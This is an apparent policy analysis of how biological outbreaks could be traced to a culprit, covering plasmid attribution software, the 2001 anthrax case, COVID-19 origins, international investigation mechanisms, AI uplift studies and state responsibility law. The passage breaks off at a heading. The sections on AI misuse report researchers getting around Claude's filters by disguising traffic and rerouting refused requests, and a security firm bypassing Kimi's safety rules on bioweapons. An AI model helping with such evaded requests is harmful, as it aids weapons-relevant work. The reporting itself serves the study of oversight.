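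Nearly all the published work on tracing engineered DNA uses plasmids from Addgene, a non-profit repository through which biologists share them. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA* (Nielsen and Voigt, 2018) describes a neural network trained on 42,364 sequences from 2,230 laboratories. *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley et al., 2020) reports higher accuracy and an attempt to predict the country a sequence came from. *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille et al., 2021) presents a program that compares sequences directly instead of using machine learning. The program can show which stretches of DNA led to a match, which matters if an accused government asks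 for reasons.

A public competition in 2020 produced even more accurate models. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) describes how 299 teams tried to identify the makers of plasmids in a set of 81,833. The organisers pooled laboratories that had deposited fewer than ten plasmids, which left 1,314 possible answers.

| Method | First guess right | Right laboratory among the first ten |
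|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70% | 85% |
| Wang and colleagues | 76% | 85% |
| Competition winner | 82% | 95% |
| Prizewinning models combined | 83% | 95% |

In *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (2021), Camargo, Soares and colleagues describe a method that ranked the correct laboratory among its top ten candidates 90% of the time. They say it could outperform the 2018 network with a tenth of the data.

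Ruling out a suspect is often more useful than naming one. The competition's winning model needed a list of only 11 laboratories to include the true maker 95% of the time, and the combined model needed 177 to include it 99% of the time. If a rival's institute were not on the longer list, officials would have reason to look elsewhere, provided the database included the institute's work.

Officials would also want to know how far to trust the software's confidence in its answers. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer with 90% confidence, it is right about nine times in ten. Crook and colleagues found that the confidence of three of the four prizewinning models was off by an average of 23.5 percentage points, while the fourth was off by only 3.4. A minister who relied on a 90% confidence figure from one of those three would have been misled. The organisers had not rewarded calibration,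 so it can probably be improved.

#### From plasmids to a new virus

Crook and colleagues call the Addgene problem a highly simplified version of the real one. The database contains similar kinds of DNA, carefully catalogued, from people who wanted credit for their work. A military laboratory that works in secret would not deposit its plasmids there. If there were an even chance that the real maker was missing from the data, a program that identifies the right laboratory 83% of the time when the maker is present would be right only about 42% of the time. It might point to an innocent laboratory in most of the remaining cases.

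A virus also contains less evidence for the software to use. An engineered plasmid is the product of many human decisions, while an altered virus may be natural except for a few changes. It also mutates as it spreads from person to person. And if the outbreak began with a natural virus that researchers had collected, there is no designer to find. The published accuracy figures should therefore not be used to predict how well the software would do on a new virus.

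AI design tools make an engineered pathogen harder to trace to its designer, but perhaps easier to recognise as engineered. When a model makes some of the choices a person used to make, the result reflects the person's habits less and the tool's more. Many laboratories may use the same tool, so recognising it would narrow the search less than recognising a designer. But a sequence that resembles nothing in nature would at least show that someone had made it. The Addgene plasmids in these studies date from before AI design became common, so the published figures don't measure either effect. Investigators might learn more from an AI company's records of what users asked, if it kept any.

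### The anthrax letters

The investigation of the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States is the best-documented attempt to trace a biological attack to its source. That September and October, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so there was no danger of a pandemic, but the case shows how long tracing an attack can take even when it is obviously deliberate from the start.

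The anthrax letters arrived within weeks of the 11 September attacks and carried slogans meant to look like the work of Islamist militants. Suspicion soon turned to Iraq, which had once had an anthrax programme. In late October ABC News reported that tests had found bentonite, a clay that its sources associated with Iraqi anthrax. The White House denied the report, and later analysis found no such additive. By the time of the report, geneticists had identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which came from a cow in Texas and was kept mainly in American laboratories. Suspicion of Iraq persisted. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell recalled the letters when he told the UN Security Council about Iraq's weapons, though he did not say that Iraq had sent them.

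The FBI spent years looking for the laboratory where the anthrax mailed in 2001 originated. It first focused on Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest" in 2002. Hatfill sued, and in 2008 the government settled for about $5.8 million and cleared him.

Meanwhile scientists had noticed that a few of the spores from the letters grew into colonies of unusual shape. They sequenced these variants, found the mutations responsible, and developed tests for four of them. The FBI then collected more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories in the United States and abroad. Only eight contained all four mutations, and the FBI traced all eight to a single flask at the US Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher there, was responsible for the flask. Others had access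 to it, and the FBI used conventional detective work, including records of Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, to rule them out. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review its methods. Their committee reported in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with an origin in the flask but did not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen in a separate culture. The spores in the letters also could not have come straight from the flask, since someone had grown at least one further batch. The committee concluded that science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. The Justice Department replied that its case had never rested on science alone. Because Ivins had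 died, no jury weighed the two positions.

The investigators had advantages they would lack against a rival state. The suspected laboratories were mostly American, so the FBI could demand samples, search offices and question staff under threat of prosecution. The bacteria also came from a known strain with a documented history. Even so, the FBI took almost seven years to identify its final suspect.

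### COVID-19

The first known cluster of COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019. Nearly seven years later, official bodies still disagree, mainly about whether the outbreak began with an infection from an animal or an accident during research. US intelligence agencies have all judged that nobody developed the virus as a weapon, and by 2023 almost all thought that nobody had engineered it.

#### The American agencies

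In the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021), four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, favoured a natural infection with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and three other agencies took no side. Low confidence generally means that the information is scant or questionable, while moderate confidence means that it is plausible and credibly sourced but not strong enough to justify higher confidence.

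By 2023 the Department of Energy had joined the FBI in favouring a laboratory accident as the origin of COVID-19, and the CIA followed in January 2025. According to AllSides' *New CIA assessment claims COVID-19 virus 'probably' came from Chinese laboratory* (2025), the CIA's change did not result from new intelligence. The Biden administration had asked for the review, and President Trump's CIA director released the result.

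A fuller account of that change came out only in June 2026, when a lawsuit by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group, led the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to release an NIC memo dated 17 January 2025. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that the NIC and four agencies still favoured a natural origin, and that the agencies considered both explanations plausible. Two unnamed agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting. The agencies also planned to set up a panel of outside experts, but it is unclear whether they did.

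| Body | More likely cause, January 2025 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Research-related accident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Research-related accident | Low |
| CIA | Research-related accident | Low |
| NIC and four unnamed agencies | Natural infection from an animal | Low in 2021; any later change is not public |

The number of agencies on each side is a poor guide to the odds of a laboratory accident, because they share much of the same evidence and can't all interpret it independently. Justin Hart, whose newsletter argues for a laboratory origin, makes the better point that every agency that has publicly changed its position has moved towards an accident. But two of the three agencies that favour an accident do so with low confidence.

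Hart also quotes an October 2023 memo from the same release about gaps in the intelligence. Its writers said that the agencies had no staff with relevant expertise working solely on the question and planned no specific action on the first two gaps listed. They also said that information that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would count heavily in favour of an accident. So part of the uncertainty comes from American priorities, as well as Chinese secrecy.

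Much of the record remains secret. ODNI (2026) said in its covering letter that seven other departments and agencies, including the CIA and the FBI, had withheld parts of the two memos. A less redacted version in November confirmed the CIA's low confidence. Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*, reports that later that month a retired CIA officer argued that some reports had stayed readable after redaction, which would weaken ODNI's claim that it could release no more.

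Two days after that letter, in June 2026, the departing intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, released a much larger set of documents titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. Her office accused Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious-disease official, of manipulating the agencies' assessments and lying to Congress. IBTimes UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* (2026) described the documents as real but the science as much less settled than their title implied.

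The most relevant document on the virus's origin is a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. According to The Washington Times (2026), its analysts found that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had all the conditions for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus in mid-to-late 2019, including related viruses and work on altering them. This shows only that an accident could have happened there, and the NIC's memo, written more than four years later, did not treat the matter as closed.

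#### The case for a natural origin

WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, SAGO, has made the broadest international review of how the COVID-19 pandemic began. Its 27 members worked for more than three years. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested an infection from animals, either directly from bats or through another species.

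Much of this evidence concerns the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Many early patients had been there, and many of those with no known link to it lived nearby. Market swabs showed the virus in the same stalls as genetic material from animals that can catch it. This doesn't prove that those animals were infected, but it places a possible source at the market shortly before it closed on 1 January 2020. The early genomes also fall into two lineages, which some researchers interpret as two separate jumps into people. Two jumps would be easier to explain by a busy animal trade than by a laboratory accident, which would have had to happen twice.

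A natural origin for COVID-19 also has a precedent. The SARS virus of 2002–03 began in bats and reached people through animals sold in markets, chiefly civets. Some bat viruses from Laos attach to human cells with a part almost identical to that of the COVID-19 virus, so that feature did not need to be engineered. The most disputed feature is the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus's spike protein that helps it infect human cells and is absent from its closest known relatives. More distant coronaviruses do have such sites, and coronaviruses often exchange genetic material, so SAGO considered a natural explanation sufficient.

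Chinese scientists tested 457 animal samples from the market and found no virus, but SAGO noted that they had tested few of the species most likely to carry it and that many animals were probably gone before sampling began. No one has found the virus on the farms that supplied the market either. Without evidence of an infected animal, SAGO could not rule out that an infected person brought the virus to the market, where it then spread easily.

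#### The case for an accident

The COVID-19 outbreak began in Wuhan, which has one of the world's leading centres for research on bat coronaviruses and is far from the regions where scientists have found the virus's closest known wild relatives. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had stored a sample of one of those relatives, RaTG13, since about 2013. The institute was also a partner in a 2018 proposal, led by the American non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, to study and alter bat coronaviruses. The US defence research agency rejected it. People who think a research accident is the likelier explanation argue that researchers might have done the work with other funding, and that such work could have produced the virus's unusual furin cleavage site.

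Laboratory infections happen in many countries. ODNI also reported in 2023 that some researchers at the Wuhan institute probably had not taken adequate safety precautions. Several of the institute's staff fell ill in autumn 2019 with symptoms that fit both COVID-19 and ordinary seasonal illness.

No one has shown that any laboratory had SARS-CoV-2, or a sufficiently close ancestor, before the outbreak. RaTG13 is 96.1% identical to it, with about 1,200 differences across roughly 30,000 letters of genome. US agencies expect a direct ancestor to be more than 99% identical, with fewer than 300 differences. They also found no direct evidence of an accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *Defense Intelligence Agency considered lab leak scenario in March 2020* reports that some of the agency's analysts thought in 2020 that the escape of an engineered virus was consistent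 with the institute's capabilities, but the agency's official position remained that the origin was unknown.

Neither explanation therefore has the evidence that would settle the matter. Scientists have published a great deal about the market and bats, but almost no independent research on the laboratories. The lack of evidence for an accident would count for more if outsiders had been able to investigate them.

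#### What China says and what it has withheld

The Chinese government says that outside experts have already searched for the origin of COVID-19 in China. Its April 2025 white paper cites a joint study in early 2021, in which 17 Chinese and 17 international experts spent 28 days in Wuhan and judged a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". It also cites tests of 43,850 blood donations from late 2019 and of more than 80,000 animal samples, none of which showed signs of the virus. The white paper concludes that the search in China has ended, and China's National Health Commission (2025) called for a thorough investigation in the United States.

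The white paper favours a third explanation, that the virus came to Wuhan from abroad on frozen food. In 2020 Chinese scientists isolated live virus from the packaging of imported frozen food that had infected two dock workers in Qingdao, which is reasonable evidence that packaging can carry the virus. But the disease had spread worldwide by then, so the finding is weak evidence about how the virus reached Wuhan in 2019, and SAGO found no evidence of widespread infection in any other country before December of that year. The blood tests are more useful because they suggest that the virus was not circulating widely in Wuhan before December, which fits both a market origin and a recent accident.

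SAGO disputes that the work in China is finished. WHO (2025) lists three kinds of information it has requested but not received: hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets and where they came from, and records of the work and safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories. The sequences might show whether the virus jumped into people twice. The animal records could lead to an infected farm. Staff health records and inventories could support the theory of a laboratory accident or largely clear the institute. The 2021 team did not inspect the laboratories' safety measures and relied on spoken assurances from laboratory staff.

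China's health commission replied that SAGO's report contained false information and "groundless requirements", and that manipulation by certain countries had damaged it, according to CGTN (2025). Chinese officials have proposed similar inspections of coronavirus laboratories in other countries. They can also point out that the United States has not given WHO the intelligence behind its own assessments, and that Germany had not provided its material either. But a government that has been told its institute is innocent would normally gain from showing the records, and China's refusal has made a laboratory accident harder to dismiss. The refusal does not prove there was one, since a state might not want to set a precedent or expose unrelated failings.

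SAGO's Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked the group to leave their names off the report, a fourth member resigned, and a Cuban member who did sign objected to considering a laboratory accident at all. Critics on the other side complained in Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) that the report added almost nothing to what independent investigators had found. The US and Chinese governments have since used the dispute for political ends.

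### Who could investigate

No international body can enter a laboratory without the host government's consent. WHO has the scientific expertise and a clear role in outbreaks, but it depends on what governments choose to share. Its experience in Wuhan shows how little it can do if they refuse.

Under the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, any member state can report an alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, and the Secretary-General can send a team to investigate without a Security Council vote. The General Assembly set out this power in 1987 and the Council endorsed it in 1988. The mechanism has no inspectors of its own, so the UN calls on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. Teams went to Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and to Syria in 2013, each time because of alleged chemical weapons use. No Secretary-General has yet used the mechanism to investigate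 a biological attack.

Inspectors from the Syrian mission were already in Damascus when rockets hit its suburbs, and within about four weeks they reported clear evidence of the nerve agent sarin. But their mandate was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, not to identify who. Sarin victims also fall ill within minutes and near the place of attack, whereas people infected with a virus may travel for days before they feel sick. A team investigating an outbreak would therefore arrive later and have a much larger area to search.

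The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism investigates alleged uses of biological weapons, so it is poorly suited to most outbreaks that might divide the United States and China. A government that requested an investigation would be alleging an attack, and a laboratory accident would fall outside the mechanism's scope. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a country can also complain to the Security Council, but the United States and China both have a veto there. When Russia brought the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had supported, the Council voted against an inquiry.

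The Nuclear Threat Initiative has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism for outbreaks of unknown origin, which fall between the WHO's work on natural disease and the UN Secretary-General's work on weapons. Its main attraction is that a government could ask for a team without accusing anyone. The team would still need a country's permission to enter.

National agencies can start investigating sooner than any of these bodies, and in an emergency their findings would reach leaders first. But other countries may not trust those findings. Beijing would be unlikely to accept an FBI finding against a Chinese institute, just as Washington has not accepted China's finding that its own institute was not to blame.

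### How long leaders would have

In the first days of a serious outbreak, leaders have to decide whether to close borders, put forces on alert, demand access to a laboratory or accuse someone in public. On 31 January 2020, a month after Wuhan announced its first cases, the United States said it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. That decision did not depend on how the outbreak began, but a decision to impose sanctions or retaliate would.

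Investigators can have a genome within days and a first judgement about obvious engineering within weeks, but a reliable picture of the earliest cases takes months. Matching the pathogen to a particular laboratory requires samples and records that only the laboratory's own government can force it to hand over. Even with that power, investigators took years to make the match in the anthrax case, and no one has made one for COVID-19.

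Faster software would shorten only the part of tracing an outbreak that is already quick. If officials in Washington or Beijing had to decide on a response in the first month, they would probably know what the pathogen was and roughly where people had first fallen ill. To judge who was responsible, they would have to rely on whatever their intelligence agencies had collected before the outbreak and on what they already believed about the other side.

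## When the charge is that a rival's AI or laboratory helped

After an outbreak, a government may find it easier to accuse its rival of helping to cause it than of launching an attack. To prove an attack, the government needs evidence that someone ordered the release, and the pathogen's genome contains almost none. To accuse the rival of helping, it only has to find a careless laboratory or a useful AI model in the rival's country and some connection to the people who caused the outbreak.

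Governments also have little reason to start a pandemic. Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable compared with other weapons, and a contagious one could reach the attacker's own population. These drawbacks would not deter a small group that wants mass death, and a laboratory could start a pandemic by accident. Either could have used an AI model built in the other country.

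The connection would often be easy to find, because scientists already use AI for ordinary work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, checked 30 days of activity by users linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 separate research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). If one of those laboratories later had an accident, an accuser could point to its use of Claude whether or not the answers had contributed, but it would be harder to establish how much the model had helped.

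### How much AI models can help

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

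Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The models often made mistakes in the design work, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

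So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core ones, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. On that estimate, about seven of 100 beginners would succeed with only the internet and about nine would succeed with AI, though the number with AI could plausibly be anywhere from five to 16.

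The same figures can help estimate whether a culprit would have failed without AI. If nine people succeed with a model where seven would have succeeded without it, the model made the difference for two of the nine. AI would have to at least double the chance of success for an accuser to say that it *probably* made the difference, and only the top of the range is that high. This assumes that models never cause someone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. A record showing that a model solved the exact problem that had stopped the culprit would be much stronger evidence than any average.

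The trial's models are now more than a year old, and developers are less confident about newer ones. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models, so it launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that block a wide range of biology questions. This is weaker evidence than a finding that the models are dangerous, but it is somewhat more credible because Anthropic would lose sales by restricting them.

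Companies that publish open-weight models cannot add filters after release, so they have to test beforehand whether a model is safe to publish. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes such tests for a coding model, including private tests based on harmful biological work. It concludes that publishing the model was unlikely to add to the risk of a biological or chemical catastrophe. Tests of a specialised coding model provide little evidence about what a larger general model could do.

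There is little evidence on how capable the leading Chinese open-weight models are in biology. The US government's test of GLM-5.2 did not check whether the model's answers about biology were right. American and British government testers also examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, but NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That gap is only a loose guide to whether K3 also lags in biology.

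The security company Mindgard reported that it had bypassed the safety rules of two Kimi models and got them to discuss biological weapons. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* adds that the researchers did not establish whether the information would work, and that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, was reviewing the findings. After an outbreak, American officials could show that a Chinese model discusses such subjects, but they would have little published evidence that its answers would help in a laboratory.

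### Cases of misuse that companies have found

Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. As far as the company knows, no other firm had published such evidence before.

In the first case, Claude's filters blocked a request to help write a grant application for altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer its models. The platform disguised its traffic as American and was built to send questions to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit the project's research documents, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function.

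A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited this person to two of the weakest, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. In the third case, a much stronger model, Opus 5, drafted a complete grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken the virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person.

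Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely get around its controls, and says they are not evidence of an imminent threat. It does not name the countries or institutions, so outsiders cannot check its account or fairly use the biological cases against China, even though other chapters of the same report name Chinese actors.

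Google has reported one case, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. That user is closer to the lone attacker officials worry about than Anthropic's scientists, who had laboratories and training but no stated wish to hurt anyone. But a person who asks for a guide may be unable to follow it. None of the published cases includes someone with a laboratory, training and a stated wish to hurt people.

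### What investigators could prove

A company that hosts its model on its own computers can see how people use it, and its logs could show who asked what, when, and what the model answered. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic found its cases partly because it runs Claude this way. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately leaves no such record with the developer.

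| What investigators want to know | Hosted model | Open-weight model run privately |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask? | The company's logs, if it kept them | Files on the user's own machine, if they survive |
| Who was the user? | Account and payment details, which may be false | Whoever had the machine |
| Could the model have helped? | The company can test it, and others need its permission | Anyone can test the published version, but the user may have changed it |
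| Did its safeguards work? | Refusals appear in the logs | The user may have removed them |

Anthropic's cases also show the limits of logs. In the smallpox-family case, the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days. A log from such an account might prove that somebody asked a question, but not who asked it. The chikungunya platform used a service for which Anthropic kept no record of the content, and answers to the questions that Claude refused would be in another company's records. Investigators would need records from several companies, perhaps in more than one country, to reconstruct a single conversation.

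Some users combine the two kinds of model. Anthropic describes a researcher it linked to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences who used Claude to write software for jamming and targeting air defences, and connected it to a model on a private network. The company could describe the work done with Claude in detail, including a simulated scenario with targets in Taiwan, but it did not describe what the private model contributed.

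The leading American models are mostly hosted and the leading Chinese ones are mostly open-weight, a difference that would matter for blame. An American company might hold records that incriminated or cleared its own model, and Beijing could demand them. A Chinese company accused of enabling an outbreak through a published model could not produce logs to clear itself, so suspicion would be hard to confirm or dispel. The company could only invite outsiders to test the model and argue that the same information was available elsewhere.

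Washington would struggle to turn this into a case against open-weight models in general. In July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban these models, arguing that defenders need them too.

### Who built the ability

Distillation makes it harder to say whose model helped, because a Chinese model may have abilities copied from an American one. In April, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes a joint advisory, issued by US agencies in September, that calls such campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. It also reports that the agencies believe China's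 leaders tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

China rejects this. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique, said some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and said China would retaliate if Washington used the issue to suppress its companies. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that a foreign ministry spokeswoman credited China's progress to its own "self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, and American firms do use it, but this doesn't answer the charge that Chinese firms used fake accounts to do it. Anthropic says it has found campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February, and attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba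 alone.

Anthropic also says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological work even when the copied exchanges contain little biology, because better general reasoning improves performance in every subject. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so other researchers should test this claim before a government relies on it.

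Suppose a terrorist group used a Chinese open-weight model to help make a virus. American officials would say that a Chinese company had published a dangerous ability without safeguards. Chinese officials could reply that, by the agencies' own account, the ability came from the United States, but they would then have to accept the accusation of copying, which they have called groundless. American officials could hardly blame Chinese engineering after saying that copying is the core of China's strategy. Their best argument would probably be that whoever removes the safeguards is responsible for the result.

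Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi, and that DeepSeek did something similar. If this is right, a person who thought they were consulting a Chinese model may have received answers from an American one, and the most accessible log of the conversation could be in San Francisco.

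### American claims about Chinese military biology

If an outbreak began near a Chinese military laboratory, American officials would interpret it in light of claims they already make. In its 2021 report on arms-control compliance, quoted in a Senate bill published by GovInfo, the State Department expressed concern about Chinese research with both peaceful and military uses. It said it did not have enough information to determine whether China had eliminated the biological weapons programme the United States believes it once had. The department's 2024 report mentioned "possible development of toxins for military purposes", with particular concern about nerve toxins from sea creatures, according to The Washington Times (2024).

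The department added AI the following year, saying that the Chinese military had continued biological and toxin research with potential military applications in 2024 and was using AI in the work (The Washington Times, 2025). The Maine Wire (2025), a regional news site, reported that the department could not determine whether China was currently developing biological weapons. The claim is therefore much weaker than an accusation that China uses AI to build them. Toxins also do not cause pandemics, so much of what worries the department has no direct bearing on one.

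China denies that it has a biological weapons programme and says its research is defensive. A summary in The Washington Times, written with the help of AI and so a weak source, says Beijing also accuses the United States of developing such weapons and has invited international inspection of its own facilities. Chinese officials have for years asked Washington to explain its military laboratories at home and the foreign ones it supports. They also say, correctly, that the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, which weakens American complaints that nobody can check what China is doing. But the invitation means little unless inspectors can choose the sites, and China has not given WHO the laboratory records it requested about COVID-19.

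### When a state is responsible for private actors

If a state's army or government laboratory caused an outbreak, its conduct would legally count as the state's. The accuser would still have to show that the state had broken an obligation, since an accident can happen despite reasonable care. A breach might be easier to argue if the government concealed the outbreak, because WHO's International Health Regulations require governments to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it.

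A state is not automatically responsible for what private companies and groups do. Under the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001, their conduct counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice had applied a strict version of this test in 1986. It held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, whom it had armed, trained and financed, because it had not had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The United States was still responsible for its own acts of support.

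By that standard, a government that merely allowed a company to publish a model would not be responsible for an attack by someone who downloaded it. China would not be responsible for the companies' distillation either if, as the American agencies describe it, the government encouraged the companies without directing them. A government can become responsible later if it adopts the conduct as its own. The court found that Iran did this in 1979, when it endorsed the students who had seized the American embassy in Tehran. Defending an accused company in a press conference would not normally go that far.

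The more promising legal claim is that the state itself failed to prevent harm. Due diligence is the duty to take reasonable steps to stop people under a state's authority from seriously harming other states, so harm alone does not prove a breach. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters had killed 44 British sailors. Nobody had established who laid them, but the court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court also allowed Britain to rely more on inference because Albania controlled the territory where the evidence was. An accuser could use that reasoning against a government that refused to open a laboratory.

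If the charge involves an AI model, the argument would depend on what the government knew and could have done. Published tests showing that a Chinese model answers dangerous questions might count as a warning to Beijing, which has the power to regulate the developer. Washington could face the same argument, since Anthropic says it shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with government authorities. A government that had required testing before release and acted on the results would have a good defence even if someone later misused the model.

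Two international instruments add more specific duties. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory, and Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires states to pass and enforce laws that bar non-state groups from acquiring them. Both predate modern AI, and neither specifies whether publishing a general-purpose model that can answer biology questions counts as assistance.

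The United States would have some trouble invoking a general duty of due diligence. In a 2021 statement to the UN on how international law applies to cyberspace, it said it had not found enough state practice to show that such a duty exists. Washington could instead rely on the treaties or argue that dangerous biology is a special case, but Beijing could quote the statement in reply.

Even a successful claim might not bring compensation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no money because Bosnia had not shown that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had met that duty. A country that suffered an outbreak would face the same problem if a rival's AI model had raised the culprit's chances of success by a third, since the culprit might have succeeded without it.

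No court is likely to hear such a dispute, since neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, so each would judge the other's conduct for itself. A country that found a breach could respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps short of force that must be proportionate to the injury. But the United States does not claim to need a breach by China to restrict chip sales, and it could tighten its controls on a suspicion that would fail all of these legal tests.

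## Accusations of biological attack before COVID-19

Governments have accused rivals of biological wrongdoing on evidence too weak to hold up in court. Since 1950 the great powers have publicly made at least five such accusations: that the United States waged germ warfare in Korea, that a Soviet military laboratory leaked anthrax, that the Soviet Union gave its allies poisons to use in Southeast Asia, that the US Army created AIDS, and that the United States supported biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine.

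If blame worsens rivalries, relations should have deteriorated after each accusation in ways that other events don't explain. If rivalries lead to blame, governments should have made accusations when relations were already bad and dropped them when relations improved. Telling the two apart requires examining what the accuser alleged, how good its evidence was, what it did next, and how arms competition and cooperation changed.

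### Germ warfare in Korea

On 22 February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea's foreign minister announced that American planes were dropping insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, supported him two days later. In March Zhou said that 448 American aircraft had spread germs over north-east China in less than a week. The Soviet Union took the charge to the UN and devoted a quarter of its media coverage to it for a month, according to *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016).

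Many people had reason to believe the charge. Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and the United States had granted immunity to the officers responsible in return for their data. Chinese officials displayed photographs of insects and bacteria. About 25 captured American airmen signed detailed confessions, but all of them retracted their confessions after going home. Two foreign commissions, both organised by Soviet-backed groups, endorsed the charge without doing fieldwork. Joseph Needham, the British biochemist who led the larger one, said he had accepted the word of Chinese scientists.

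Critics noted that the insects had been found on snow, where they would have frozen, and that some of them could not carry the diseases they were said to spread. China counted 955 germ-warfare sorties in one month but never claimed to have shot down a plane carrying such weapons. Leitenberg says the only biological weapon the United States produced before the war ended was a fungus that attacks wheat. Leitenberg (2019) reports that in 2002 American and Chinese scientists did a genetic analysis of about 200 anthrax samples from Chinese collections, including some that China had attributed to American attacks, and found that all were native Chinese strains.

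#### The Soviet documents

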